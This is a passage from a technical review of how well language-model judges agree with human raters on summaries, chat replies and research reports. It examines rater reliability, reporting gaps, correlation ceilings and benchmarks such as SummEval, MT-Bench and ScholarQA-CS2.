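Both groups' recorded answers split 60 to 40, but 40 people in group A think a judge that says "yes" is wrong, while nobody in group B does. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single choices cannot in general be used to work out which answers raters would have accepted, even if raters never make mistakes. The exception is a task specified so fully that each rater finds only one option reasonable.

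To address this, they let raters tick every option they find reasonable, then compare the judge with the share of raters who accept each option. They tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. The standard method chooses a judge by its agreement with raters' single choices. In the worst case, it led to a judge that performed 31% worse than the one chosen with the fuller ratings.

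A case study in the first version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* gives an idea of how this can happen. Judges had to decide which online comments to filter out as toxic. The existing human ratings were single choices, so the researchers tried several assumptions about how often a rater who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. If such raters never would, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same filtering decision as the raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If they would 40% of the time, the figures were 42% and 100%. The recorded ratings were the same in both cases, and yet the better judge became the worse one. (Mistral Small probably flagged nearly everything, which is a fine policy only if nearly everything is arguably toxic.)

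The same version includes simulations of how best to spend a rating budget. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. But one rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well as three on an underspecified task, so writing better instructions may be cheaper. Raters' random mistakes did less harm than expected, because they lower the measured performance of all judges similarly and mostly preserve their order. The simulations drew raters' opinions at random, so the size of these effects in real data is uncertain.

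Long reports probably leave more room for several defensible ratings than online comments, which are short. Asking raters to mark "3 or 4" when they think either rating fits would take almost no extra effort.

### What published studies report

To tell whether raters disagree because of mistakes, unclear criteria or taste, a reader needs to know who the raters were, what instructions they had and how closely they agreed. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that most papers leave out much of this information.

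The researchers started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. A keyword search and a majority vote of three language models narrowed these to 1,891 that studied long or open-ended text and used human evaluation. Five people then read a sample of 356 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that 284 met both conditions. For each of these, they recorded which of 20 details the paper reported, counting any mention, however brief.

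The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported them all. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report about 15 or 16, since not every detail applies to every study. The table shows 14 of the 20.

| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Which qualities people rated | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
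| Any background information on the raters | 71% |
| A reason for choosing those qualities | 52% |
| Instructions to the raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How the team settled disagreements | 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure good ratings | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals | 10% |
| Removal of bad ratings | 6% |
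| A power analysis | 0% |

None of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Habit or budget therefore seems to have mostly determined the number of texts rated, which ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170. Among the papers that gave the number of raters, three was the most common (32%), followed by two (20%).

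Low agreement between raters could come from bad instructions or from real differences of taste, and Mei and colleagues warn that the usual measures don't distinguish between the two. Majority vote is the most common way of settling disagreements among papers that report their method, and it discards the minority's view even when that view is defensible.

The readers who checked papers for this study had some trouble agreeing. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether a paper reported something, which sounds much easier than rating a story, yet agreement averaged 81% with a kappa of 0.51. The study's template paragraph for other researchers gives 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same check, so even a paper about such details seems to have made an error in reporting them.

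Mei and colleagues also report that human evaluation is in decline for long texts. Their counts by conference add up as follows:

| Year | Papers on long texts | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

The share of long-text papers with human evaluation fell by 23 percentage points, all of it in 2025. The number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled over the two years, but the number of papers on long texts almost tripled. Language models classified the papers fairly roughly, and 72 of the 356 sampled papers turned out not to qualify, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Still, classification errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop that large.

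Human ratings are now also used to test the language-model judges that replace them. At EMNLP, one of the largest of these conferences, the share of papers in which people and a judge rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025, although Mei and colleagues describe this use as rising. They saw no obvious improvement in reporting among these papers, where errors in the human ratings affect both the evaluation of the texts and the test of the judge.

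### The highest correlation a judge could reach

If a paper reports how strongly its raters correlate, a reader can estimate how high a judge's correlation could have been. Suppose each rater's score is a shared quality plus the rater's own error, and the errors are independent and equally large. Then the correlation $r$ between two raters equals the share of the variance in one rater's scores that comes from the shared quality, and the remaining share, $1 - r$, comes from error.

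Averaging the scores of $k$ raters leaves the shared quality as it was and divides the variance of the error by $k$. The reliability of the mean, which is the share of its variance that comes from the shared quality, is therefore

$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

An error-free judge would give every text a score equal to its shared quality, so the judge's reliability would be 1. If two sets of scores measure the same quality with independent errors, their correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The mean of $k$ raters has reliability $R_k$, so the judge's correlation with that mean would be $\sqrt{R_k}$.

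Morabito and colleagues asked participants to work with a chatbot to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5 on four qualities per task, averaged over three runs. For the job application messages, the qualities were naturalness, professionalism, persuasiveness and quality of writing. As a check, three members of the research group rated 54 submissions for each task without seeing GPT-5's scores.

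On the outreach messages, two raters correlated at 0.28 on average. With three raters,

$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.28}{1 + 2 \times 0.28} = \frac{0.84}{1.56} = 0.54 \qquad \sqrt{R_3} = 0.73$$

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.17 with the mean of the three human raters' scores. The raters were unreliable, but an error-free judge could still have reached about 0.73, so the raters' disagreement does not explain most of the gap between 0.17 and a perfect correlation.

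Morabito and colleagues, by contrast, call agreement between humans the "practical ceiling" for a judge, reasoning that a judge can't be expected to agree with raters more than the raters agree with each other. Averaged over the three tasks, the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.298, and the judge's scores correlated with the raters' mean at 0.301. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge did about as well as a person.

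A judge can correlate with a rater more strongly than two raters correlate with each other, because both raters make errors. These raters correlate with each other at 0.28, so an error-free judge would correlate with a single rater at $\sqrt{0.28} = 0.53$. Its correlation with the raters' mean score would be higher still, because the mean contains less error. This pattern appeared in the picture task, where the judge's correlation was 0.575 and the raters' was 0.387.

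A fairer human benchmark is the correlation a fourth rater of the same kind would have with the mean of the first three. By the same reasoning, it is $\sqrt{r R_3}$.

| Task | Two raters | A fourth rater and the mean of three | GPT-5 and the mean of three | Error-free judge and the mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Outreach message | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
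| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

On this comparison, GPT-5 and a person had similar averages, but GPT-5 did somewhat better at judging how closely two pictures match and about half as well at judging messages and jokes.

However, the samples are small. With 54 messages, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's correlation of 0.17 runs from about -0.10 to 0.42. This includes 0.39, so the judge might be as good as a fourth rater, but it excludes the ceiling of 0.73. The ceiling is also an estimate. It would be 0.59 if the true correlation between raters were 0.15, and 0.82 if that correlation were 0.40.

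GPT-5 may also have been grading something slightly different from what the raters graded. Its instructions included the job description and the task's rules, such as addressing the message to Dr. Rogers and signing it "J. Doe", while the human raters saw only the message. A letter that began "Dear Hiring Manager" would look normal to the raters but careless to GPT-5. The test would have been cleaner if both had been given the same information. The messages were also only a few paragraphs long, so the example is more useful for showing the arithmetic than for judging how well models grade long reports.

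### What the formula assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that raters' errors are independent. If all three raters prefer confident messages, their shared preference raises $r$ and the formula counts it as quality. A judge that isn't swayed by confidence would then fall short of the ceiling, while one with the same preference could reach it. Close agreement among raters who all skimmed a text would also inflate $r$.

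The formula also counts differences in taste between raters as error. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people think on average, but a judge that learns the tastes of these particular raters can score above the ceiling. Hashemi and colleagues designed their method to learn such tastes and adjust its predictions to each rater. A judge could also score above the ceiling by making some of the same mistakes as the raters, for instance because it also loses track of long documents.

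Raters differ in reliability, so using a single $r$ is a simplification, and a mean that includes one careless rater may be less reliable than the formula suggests. The results are also approximate because the derivation is for Pearson's correlation, while Morabito and colleagues report Spearman's. Finally, $r$ depends on the texts, and would be higher if some of the messages had been very bad, because people agree more easily about large differences.

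The calculation is worth doing despite these reservations, and it can make a low correlation look either better or worse. HelloEval's five student raters correlated at 0.70 on average, so the ceiling would be 0.84 even if only one of them had rated each text. If raters correlate at 0.28, a team would need 11 of them per text to bring the ceiling to 0.90, and few studies of long texts can pay for that many.

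### Sixteen managers and one judge

Ozturk Birim and colleagues did use that many raters, though on few texts. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro recommend decisions for business scenarios, such as whether to launch an AI companion that users become dependent on. Sixteen practising managers rated ten of its answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria: how well the answer respected the constraints, whether they agreed with it, how well it justified the decision and how easily a company could act on it. Each manager therefore gave 40 scores. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same answers.

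Pairs of managers correlated at 0.158 on average, while the judge correlated with the mean of all 16 managers at 0.715. One pair of managers correlated at 0.88, however, so Ozturk Birim and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the judge follows the consensus more consistently than any expert follows another.

Part of the judge's lead comes from averaging the managers' scores. The formula gives the mean of 16 managers' scores a reliability of 0.75, even though each manager's scores are mostly noise by this measure. A seventeenth manager should correlate with that mean at about 0.34, not 0.158. The judge's 0.715 is still twice as high, and not far below the estimated ceiling of 0.87. So a judge can match a group's opinion better than a typical member of the same profession would, at least on answers of about 100 words.

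This result is weaker because the managers scored generously. Their scores averaged 4.58 out of 5, so at least 79% must have been 4s or 5s. Rounding to so few numbers can hide small differences that two people both see, while averaging 16 scores can recover them. The low correlation between managers may therefore reflect the coarse scale as much as real disagreement, which makes it an easy benchmark to beat.

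The judge was also much stricter, with an average of 3.53, and only 57.5% of its scores were within a point of the managers' mean. It gave its lowest average, 3.20, for respecting the constraints, where the managers gave their highest, 4.66. But the judge and the managers ranked the answers very similarly on that criterion, with a correlation of 0.898. A company could use such a judge to pick the better of two answers, but not to decide whether an answer is good enough.

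For ease of acting on the advice, the correlation was only 0.530 and not statistically significant. Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute this to scores near the top of the scale. That may be part of the reason, since the judge also gave this criterion its highest average, 4.10. But the managers' scores were just as high for respecting the constraints, and the correlation for that criterion was strong. With ten answers per criterion, chance is at least as good an explanation. The 40 scores all come from the same ten answers, so even the overall correlation rests on less evidence than 40 independent scores would provide.

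Scores near the top cause a similar problem for kappa. In *MARCH* (2025), nearly all raters answered "yes" when asked whether long answers were good, and kappa was low even though raw agreement was very high. The paper reasonably argues that the low kappa does not reflect real disagreement. But such ratings are little use for testing a judge, because a judge that always answered "yes" would match them almost perfectly.

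## Agreement on summaries and chat replies

Researchers have tested judge models most thoroughly on summaries and chat replies. Unlike most chat replies, a summary has a source to check it against.

### SummEval and the first GPT-4 results

The standard test set for summaries is older than the practice of using language models as judges. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected summaries of 100 news articles from 16 systems, 1,600 in all. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

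- coherence, meaning that the sentences build into an organised whole
- consistency, meaning that the article supports every statement
- fluency, meaning that each sentence is well formed
- relevance, meaning that the summary selects the important content and leaves out the rest

The experts' first ratings agreed with each other less (an alpha of 0.41) than the crowd workers' did (0.49). The experts then reviewed scores that were more than two points away from a colleague's, this time seeing their colleagues' scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of the rise must come from corrected mistakes, and some probably comes from experts deferring to their colleagues. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. Crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four qualities, and in one example they treated repeated words as a factual error.

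*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) still uses SummEval, comparing 17 open models with all eight of its human raters. The paper's statistical model allows for some raters being harsher than others, but harshness alone can't explain why two groups' scores are unrelated.

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on SummEval in 2023 and compared it with UniEval, a smaller model trained for evaluation. They measured each one's Spearman correlation with human scores for single summaries.

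| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The often quoted average for GPT-4 is 0.514, although the four figures in its row average 0.536. Either way, GPT-4 matched human raters far better than word overlap did. It was modestly ahead of UniEval on most qualities and barely ahead on coherence.

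Human scores for two of the four qualities, consistency and fluency, vary little. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that 89% of the consistency scores and 88% of the fluency scores are 5s, so the correlations depend heavily on the remaining tenth or so. Model judges give far fewer 5s by default. Gemini Pro almost never gave one for fluency. Gemini Flash gave one 1% of the time, but 68% of the time after seeing four graded examples.

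The systems are also old, mostly from 2017 to 2019, and several copied whole sentences from the article. An article's first three sentences, used as a summary, scored 4.98 for consistency and 4.16 for coherence, while the reference summaries scored 3.26 for coherence. SummEval therefore mostly tests whether a judge notices garbled or repetitive sentences, which current models seldom write.

### Reports, meetings and scientific articles

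Later studies cover longer sources and different faults. *UniSumEval* (2024) compared automatic graders with human raters on summaries of several kinds of text, including reports and science fiction. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human raters on summaries of long scientific texts. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), Sood, Gardiner and Condell had Qwen2.5-72B check meeting minutes fact by fact, and two people relabelled 741 of its decisions.

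| Study | Measure | Factual consistency | Coverage | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UniSumEval*, best judges | correlation | up to 0.68 | up to 0.68 | up to 0.51 (conciseness) |
| *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* | kappa | 0.58 | 0.63 (informativeness) | 0.62 (accessibility) |
| Sood and colleagues | kappa | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.57 to 0.63 (conciseness) |

The rows use different measures, so figures can be compared only within a row. Differences in the middle row mean little because they come from 15 samples.

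None of the three has a figure for fluency. Newer benchmarks often leave it out, partly because nearly all AI-written text is fluent now. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose faithfulness, completeness and conciseness instead of older criteria such as coherence and relevance, which they consider too hard to measure.

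Language-model judges are useful for checking factual consistency, but they are too lenient. The two people who checked the meeting minutes agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.84, well above the judge's agreement with them. In 87 to 94% of the cases where both people disagreed with the judge, it had accepted a fact that they rejected. Sood and colleagues sensibly advise treating the judge's scores as upper bounds.

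Even a small error rate per sentence also makes at least one mistake likely in a long text. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with human labels on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the test set, and the weakest disagreed on up to 29%. The summaries had about five sentences each. If errors were independent, a judge that mislabels 10% of sentences would make at least one mistake in $1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$ of such summaries, and in over 99% of summaries with 50 sentences. Real errors probably cluster in difficult passages, which would make both percentages lower.

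Some of the judges tested are weak. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested a Llama 3.1 judge on SummaC, a collection of test sets for factual consistency. The judge scored 59.1% with one run and 61.4% with a majority vote over three runs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

People and judges agree even less about where an error is. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked the faulty passages in summaries. On the more lenient of two ways of counting overlap, $F_1$ was 0.28 to 0.34 between the two people and 0.16 to 0.27 between a person and a judge. In one set, the two people marked 176 and 154 passages, GPT-4o marked 258, and Gemma 3 marked 85. Two raters can therefore give a summary the same low score because of different sentences.

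In *UniSumEval*, the best judges' conciseness scores had a correlation below 0.50 with human ratings in most domains. Judges do better at comparing whole groups of summaries on form. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), crowd workers and judges both preferred human summaries to model-written ones for informativeness and faithfulness. The gap was smaller for coherence and conciseness, where some models matched or slightly beat the human summaries. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than human ones, even where people preferred the human ones. Judges may have improved since then, but the newer study also took steps to reduce their biases.

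### Why a missing point is harder to find than a wrong one

The table seems to show that judges are at least as good at grading coverage as accuracy. This is surprising, because omissions are harder to detect than wrong statements. A judge can check a statement by comparing it with the source, but to find an omission it has to work out from the source what a good summary should contain, then establish that no sentence of the summary conveys it, even in other words.

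Checking the accuracy of a 10-sentence summary takes 10 look-ups. If the original report makes 30 important points, checking coverage requires listing them and making up to $30 \times 10 = 300$ comparisons. Min and colleagues' study had the same imbalance, with 9,951 human annotations for accuracy and 188,800 for coverage.

Each of those comparisons was easy, however. Three annotators agreed more on whether a summary sentence contained a given fact (an alpha of 0.79) than on whether a sentence was accurate (0.58). For meetings, the figures were 0.80 and 0.50. The annotators didn't have to do the hard part of judging coverage, which is deciding what belongs on the list, because GPT-4o had proposed the facts from the source documents and three models had voted on them.

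The same applies to other good results on coverage. The people who checked the meeting minutes relabelled facts that the judge had extracted, so they could not show which facts it had missed. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a GPT-4o judge matched an expert auditor's labels on 522 cases better than human annotators did on almost all metrics. But two of its three questions named what to look for, the customer's issue and the agent's commitment. The task is much harder when a judge gets only a 50-page report, a summary and the question "Is anything important missing?"

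Where people have scored coverage on a scale, a judge still agreed with them less than another person would. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), three students and a judge scored 240 items from summaries of several videos. The judge's Pearson correlation with the students' mean was 0.71, which the paper compares with correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 between pairs of students. It is fairer to compare the judge with a fourth student, whose expected correlation with the mean of the other three is 0.83.

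Omissions matter because they are so common. On the English part of Min and colleagues' test set, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest completeness score, at only 55%, compared with 86% for faithfulness. (A summary has to leave things out, so not every reader would want 100%.) It is difficult to find people who can judge summaries of whole books, so *FABLES* (2024) relied on workers who had already read the books for pleasure. They labelled 3,158 claims about 26 books, and found that all the models they assessed frequently left out key events, details and themes. A judge that checks only the claims in a summary would miss these omissions.

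### MT-Bench and the missing ties

The best-known figure for chat replies is that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. It comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023, with ten in each of eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and role play. Each question has a follow-up. Six models answered, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the result was a tie unless it preferred the same answer both times.

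The 85% leaves out the ties. For the first question of each conversation, the figures were:

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |

Leaving out ties removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, and these were the close calls on which graders are most likely to disagree. After correcting for the agreement expected from random choice, GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties becomes 0.70, and its 66% agreement with ties becomes 0.49. GPT-4 did about as well as a person whether or not ties were included, so the conclusion that it was a reasonable stand-in for one more rater still holds. But the 85% figure overstates the chance that GPT-4 will be right about the next pair of replies a developer gives it.

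Dropping ties also makes weak judges look better. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time and the first version of Claude 84%. With ties included, the figures were 64% and 53%. Claude often changed its verdict when the order of the replies changed. These verdicts counted as ties, so excluding ties removed more than half of its comparisons.

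Agreement also depends on how much the compared models differ in quality. The six models in MT-Bench ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to chat. On untied votes, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were very unequal. For two recent versions of the same model, agreement is likely to be closer to 70%.

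### Matching the Arena's ranking

Chatbot Arena became the standard for validating automatic chat tests. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench each have a fixed set of prompts. A judge model grades the replies of the models being tested, usually by comparing them with a baseline model's replies, and these grades determine the models' ranking. The developers then correlate that ranking with the one from the Arena's human votes.

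The three differ mainly in their prompts and in the judge's task. AlpacaEval uses general instructions, and its later version corrects for reply length. WildBench takes difficult requests from real conversations and gives the judge a checklist for each. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard as 500 hard prompts from the Arena, with one version of GPT-4 as the judge and another as the baseline. Arena-Hard's developers found that it matched the Arena's votes better than other common automatic tests did. Drawing the prompts from the Arena probably helped.

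Correlations above 0.9 are common in such tests, but they say little about single replies. Suppose a model's replies really beat the baseline's on a share $w$ of prompts, and the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability $e$, at random. The win rate that the judge reports is then

$$w(1-e) + (1-w)e = e + (1-2e)w$$

This is a straight line in $w$, and it slopes upwards as long as $e$ is below one half. With enough prompts, a judge that is right more often than wrong will therefore put the models in the right order. If it gets 30% of verdicts wrong, models with true win rates of 80%, 50% and 20% will have measured win rates of about 62%, 50% and 38%. With 500 prompts, the typical sampling error in each figure is about 2 points, so the ranking is almost certain to be right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

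A judge could rank the models perfectly without assessing any replies, by recognising each model's style and always picking the model that is better overall. It would then be wrong on every prompt where the weaker model gave the better reply, which is nearly half of all prompts when the models are closely matched.

*JudgeBench* (2024) shows how much agreement can differ between the two levels. It consists of pairs of answers to hard questions, one right and one wrong. Arena-Hard's judging prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first, worked well for ranking chat models. With that prompt, GPT-4o chose the right answer in 57% of the JudgeBench pairs, little better than chance. Its accuracy ranged from 51% to 75% across categories. The pairs are deliberately difficult and test correctness rather than taste, and newer judges would do better.

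### Single replies from 25 models

In June 2026, Contreras measured both levels on the same replies in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, a study mainly of whether models describe their own behaviour accurately. He collected 2,500 replies, five from each of 25 models to each of 20 prompts. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on five traits, but no judge rated models from its own company. People rated 300 of the replies on the same traits, with 151 raters giving 906 ratings.

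For single replies, the Pearson correlation between the judges' average ratings and the human raters' ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging by model raised these to 0.38 and 0.78. The table gives the correlations for all five traits, along with the intraclass correlation (ICC) for single replies.

| Trait | People with people, single replies (ICC) | Judges with people, single replies (ICC) | Judges with people, averaged by model (Pearson) |
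|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness: caution and refusals | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity: disclaimers and unrequested extras | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness: adapting to the user | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness: originality and opinions | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference: withholding its own judgement | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The contrast is clearest for boldness. The judges could barely tell whether a single reply was bold, but they were fairly good at telling which models were bolder, even though each model's average covered only about 12 replies.

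The true figures may be somewhat lower. Contreras chose the 300 replies partly by the judges' scores, to include plenty of low, middling and high ones, and a wider range of scores raises correlations. When the judges' averages covered all 2,500 replies, the correlation by model was 0.63 for guardedness and 0.25 for deference. But noise in the human ratings lowered the correlations. Even averaged by model, those ratings had a reliability of only 0.62 for guardedness and 0.31 for deference, so an error-free judge could reach correlations of only roughly 0.79 and 0.56.

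Averaged by model, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The trait was supposed to measure unrequested extras, so people seem to have distinguished long replies from padded ones better than the judges did.

The judges also did best on a trait that people agreed on. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the same pattern across qualities such as completeness and conciseness, but attributed part of the pattern to qualities on which nearly every answer got the same rating.

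### The spread across 20 datasets

A judge's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with people on 20 existing datasets of human judgments, containing more than 70,000 items. The collection is called JUDGE-BENCH and is unrelated to JudgeBench. Many of the items are single sentences or short replies, so the results are not specific to long texts. Averaged over the datasets, GPT-4o's agreement with people was a Spearman correlation of 0.50 for graded scores and a kappa of 0.28 for categorical labels.

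The averages combine widely varying results. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 for deciding which of two answers followed an instruction, and -0.24 on one set about the safety of conversations. The table shows some of the Spearman correlations for graded scores. The human figure is the correlation between one rater and the combined ratings.

| Texts | GPT-4o | Best of six models | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
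| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.35 | 0.54 | none |
| Chat about set topics (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Chat in an assigned character (Persona Chat) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o exceeded the human figure on recipes, although Bavaresco and colleagues call that figure an upper bound. Disagreement among people doesn't explain the low scores in the two chat sets.

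Studies can report very different agreement even on the same texts. Liu and colleagues reported an average of 0.59 on Topical Chat with the older GPT-4, more than twice what Bavaresco and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues gave the model detailed steps and averaged many sampled scores, whereas Bavaresco and colleagues used the instructions written for human raters and told the model not to explain its answer. These differences may explain much of the gap, although Bavaresco and colleagues saw no systematic improvement when they asked for reasoning, added examples or reworded the prompts.

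Some of the worst results are partly due to missing ratings. Models often declined to rate toxic or medical content, or gave an explanation instead of a rating, and the researchers replaced each missing rating with a random one. This pulls agreement towards zero, regardless of what rating the model would have given.

Two other patterns matter more for grading long texts. On graded scores, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts, perhaps because non-experts rely more on surface features. The models also agreed more closely with people about human writing than about text from other models, which is what model judges mostly grade. The datasets also differ in their tasks, which may explain part of both differences.

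GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were best at judging verbosity and whether a text was acceptable, the two Mixtral models were best at judging coherence and consistency, and all the models were bad at judging how engaging a text was. These models are all old now, and *Rating Roulette* found that newer and larger judges generally do better, but that how well they can replace a person still varies greatly between datasets.

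## Agreement on research reports, medical answers and legal writing

Bavaresco and colleagues found that language-model judges agreed less with experts than with non-experts. This matters most for documents that only a specialist can check, such as a research review, a clinical note or a legal opinion. Specialists are expensive to hire, so most studies of such documents are small. Specialists also often disagree with each other.

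### Four metrics for a research report

Deep-research systems search the literature and write a long report with citations. ScholarQA-CS2 tests them with real users' questions about computer science, 100 for development and 100 for the final test. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each report on four metrics:

- answer recall, the share of the necessary points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that directly address the question
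- citation precision, the share of citations that at least partly support the claims they accompany
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

The overall score is the plain average of the four scores. Suppose a report covers 7 of 10 necessary points (0.70), keeps to the question in 18 of 20 paragraphs (0.90), and scores 0.88 for citation precision and 0.75 for citation recall. Its overall score is 0.81. The three missing points lower the overall score by only 0.075, however important they were.

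Answer recall, like CLEAR, compares a text with a list of required items, but a model compiles the list by pooling points from several reports, so no expert has to write an answer. Five experts compared these lists with two alternatives on 25 questions. The pooled lists won 70% of their comparisons, while human-written lists won 28%. However, a pooled list can't include a point that every report missed.

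### How the experts rated the reports

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested how well these scores match expert opinion. They hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics who had rated computer science texts before. In each session, an expert read three reports on the same question and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of medals gave three pairwise verdicts.

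The researchers used three settings, which differ in how well the experts knew the subject and in what they rated.

| Setting | Questions | What the experts rated | Sessions' worth of reports | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | assigned at random | overall preference | 200 | 600 |
| Near-expert | chosen by each expert as close to their field | each metric, then overall preference | 20 | 60 |
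| Deep-expert | written by each expert about a topic they knew intimately | each metric, then overall preference | 25 | 75 |

In the random setting, two experts rated every set of three reports. Each session took 45 to 50 minutes, and pay averaged $31 an hour, so this setting took more than 300 hours and cost nearly $10,000. Rating the metrics as well took 90 minutes per session, which helps explain why the other two settings are so small.

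### Good at ranking systems, poor at choosing between reports

The main results come from the random setting, where Kendall's tau-b between the judge's ranking of the six systems and the experts' ranking was 0.40, or 0.60 on the pairs where both experts gave the same verdict. For individual reports, tau-b was only 0.25, or 0.36 where the experts agreed.

The judge agreed with an expert on 51.6% of pairs, and two experts agreed with each other on 55.0%. Hwang and colleagues take this to mean that the judge agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other. But when both experts gave the same verdict, the judge matched it only 62.4% of the time, and disagreement between experts can't explain the other 37.6%.

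A more powerful judge might not have done much better. Five other set-ups, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 models, agreed with the experts on 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs. The best was Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, and turning reasoning on lowered its agreement to 53.3%. The judges' overall scores correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.92, so they seem to rate quality similarly to each other but differently from the experts.

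### What ties did to the figures

When ties are allowed, random choice would match an expert a third of the time, as on MT-Bench. The judge's decimal scores almost never tie exactly, so the researchers counted two reports as tied if their scores differed by less than a threshold. They set the threshold to give the judge about as many ties as the experts. This makes the comparison fairer, but the judge's ties can still fall on different pairs from the experts' ties.

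The researchers counted a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that half credit for such cases would raise agreement between experts from 55.0% to 82.9%. This can't be right, because the experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, so half credit for all of them would add only 22.5 points. Full credit would fit the figure. If the researchers used full credit, the experts picked opposite winners on only about 17% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were over whether either report was better.

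Two experts who disagree on 45% of pairs may therefore still have similar taste. For a developer choosing between two systems, it is also much less of a problem if one expert sees no difference than if the experts prefer different systems.

### One system's reports

The judge's system ranking went wrong mainly over Elicit, a commercial research assistant. The published rankings were:

| System | Experts | Judge |
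|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2's own system | 1 | 1 |
| A small model trained on that kind of answer | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI's deep research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The judge put four of the 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and three of those four involve Elicit. Without Elicit, the reported system-level tau-b rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and from 0.60 to 1.00 where the experts agreed. The judge's agreement with experts on individual pairs rises from 51.6% to 58.9%, slightly above the 57.0% agreement between experts.

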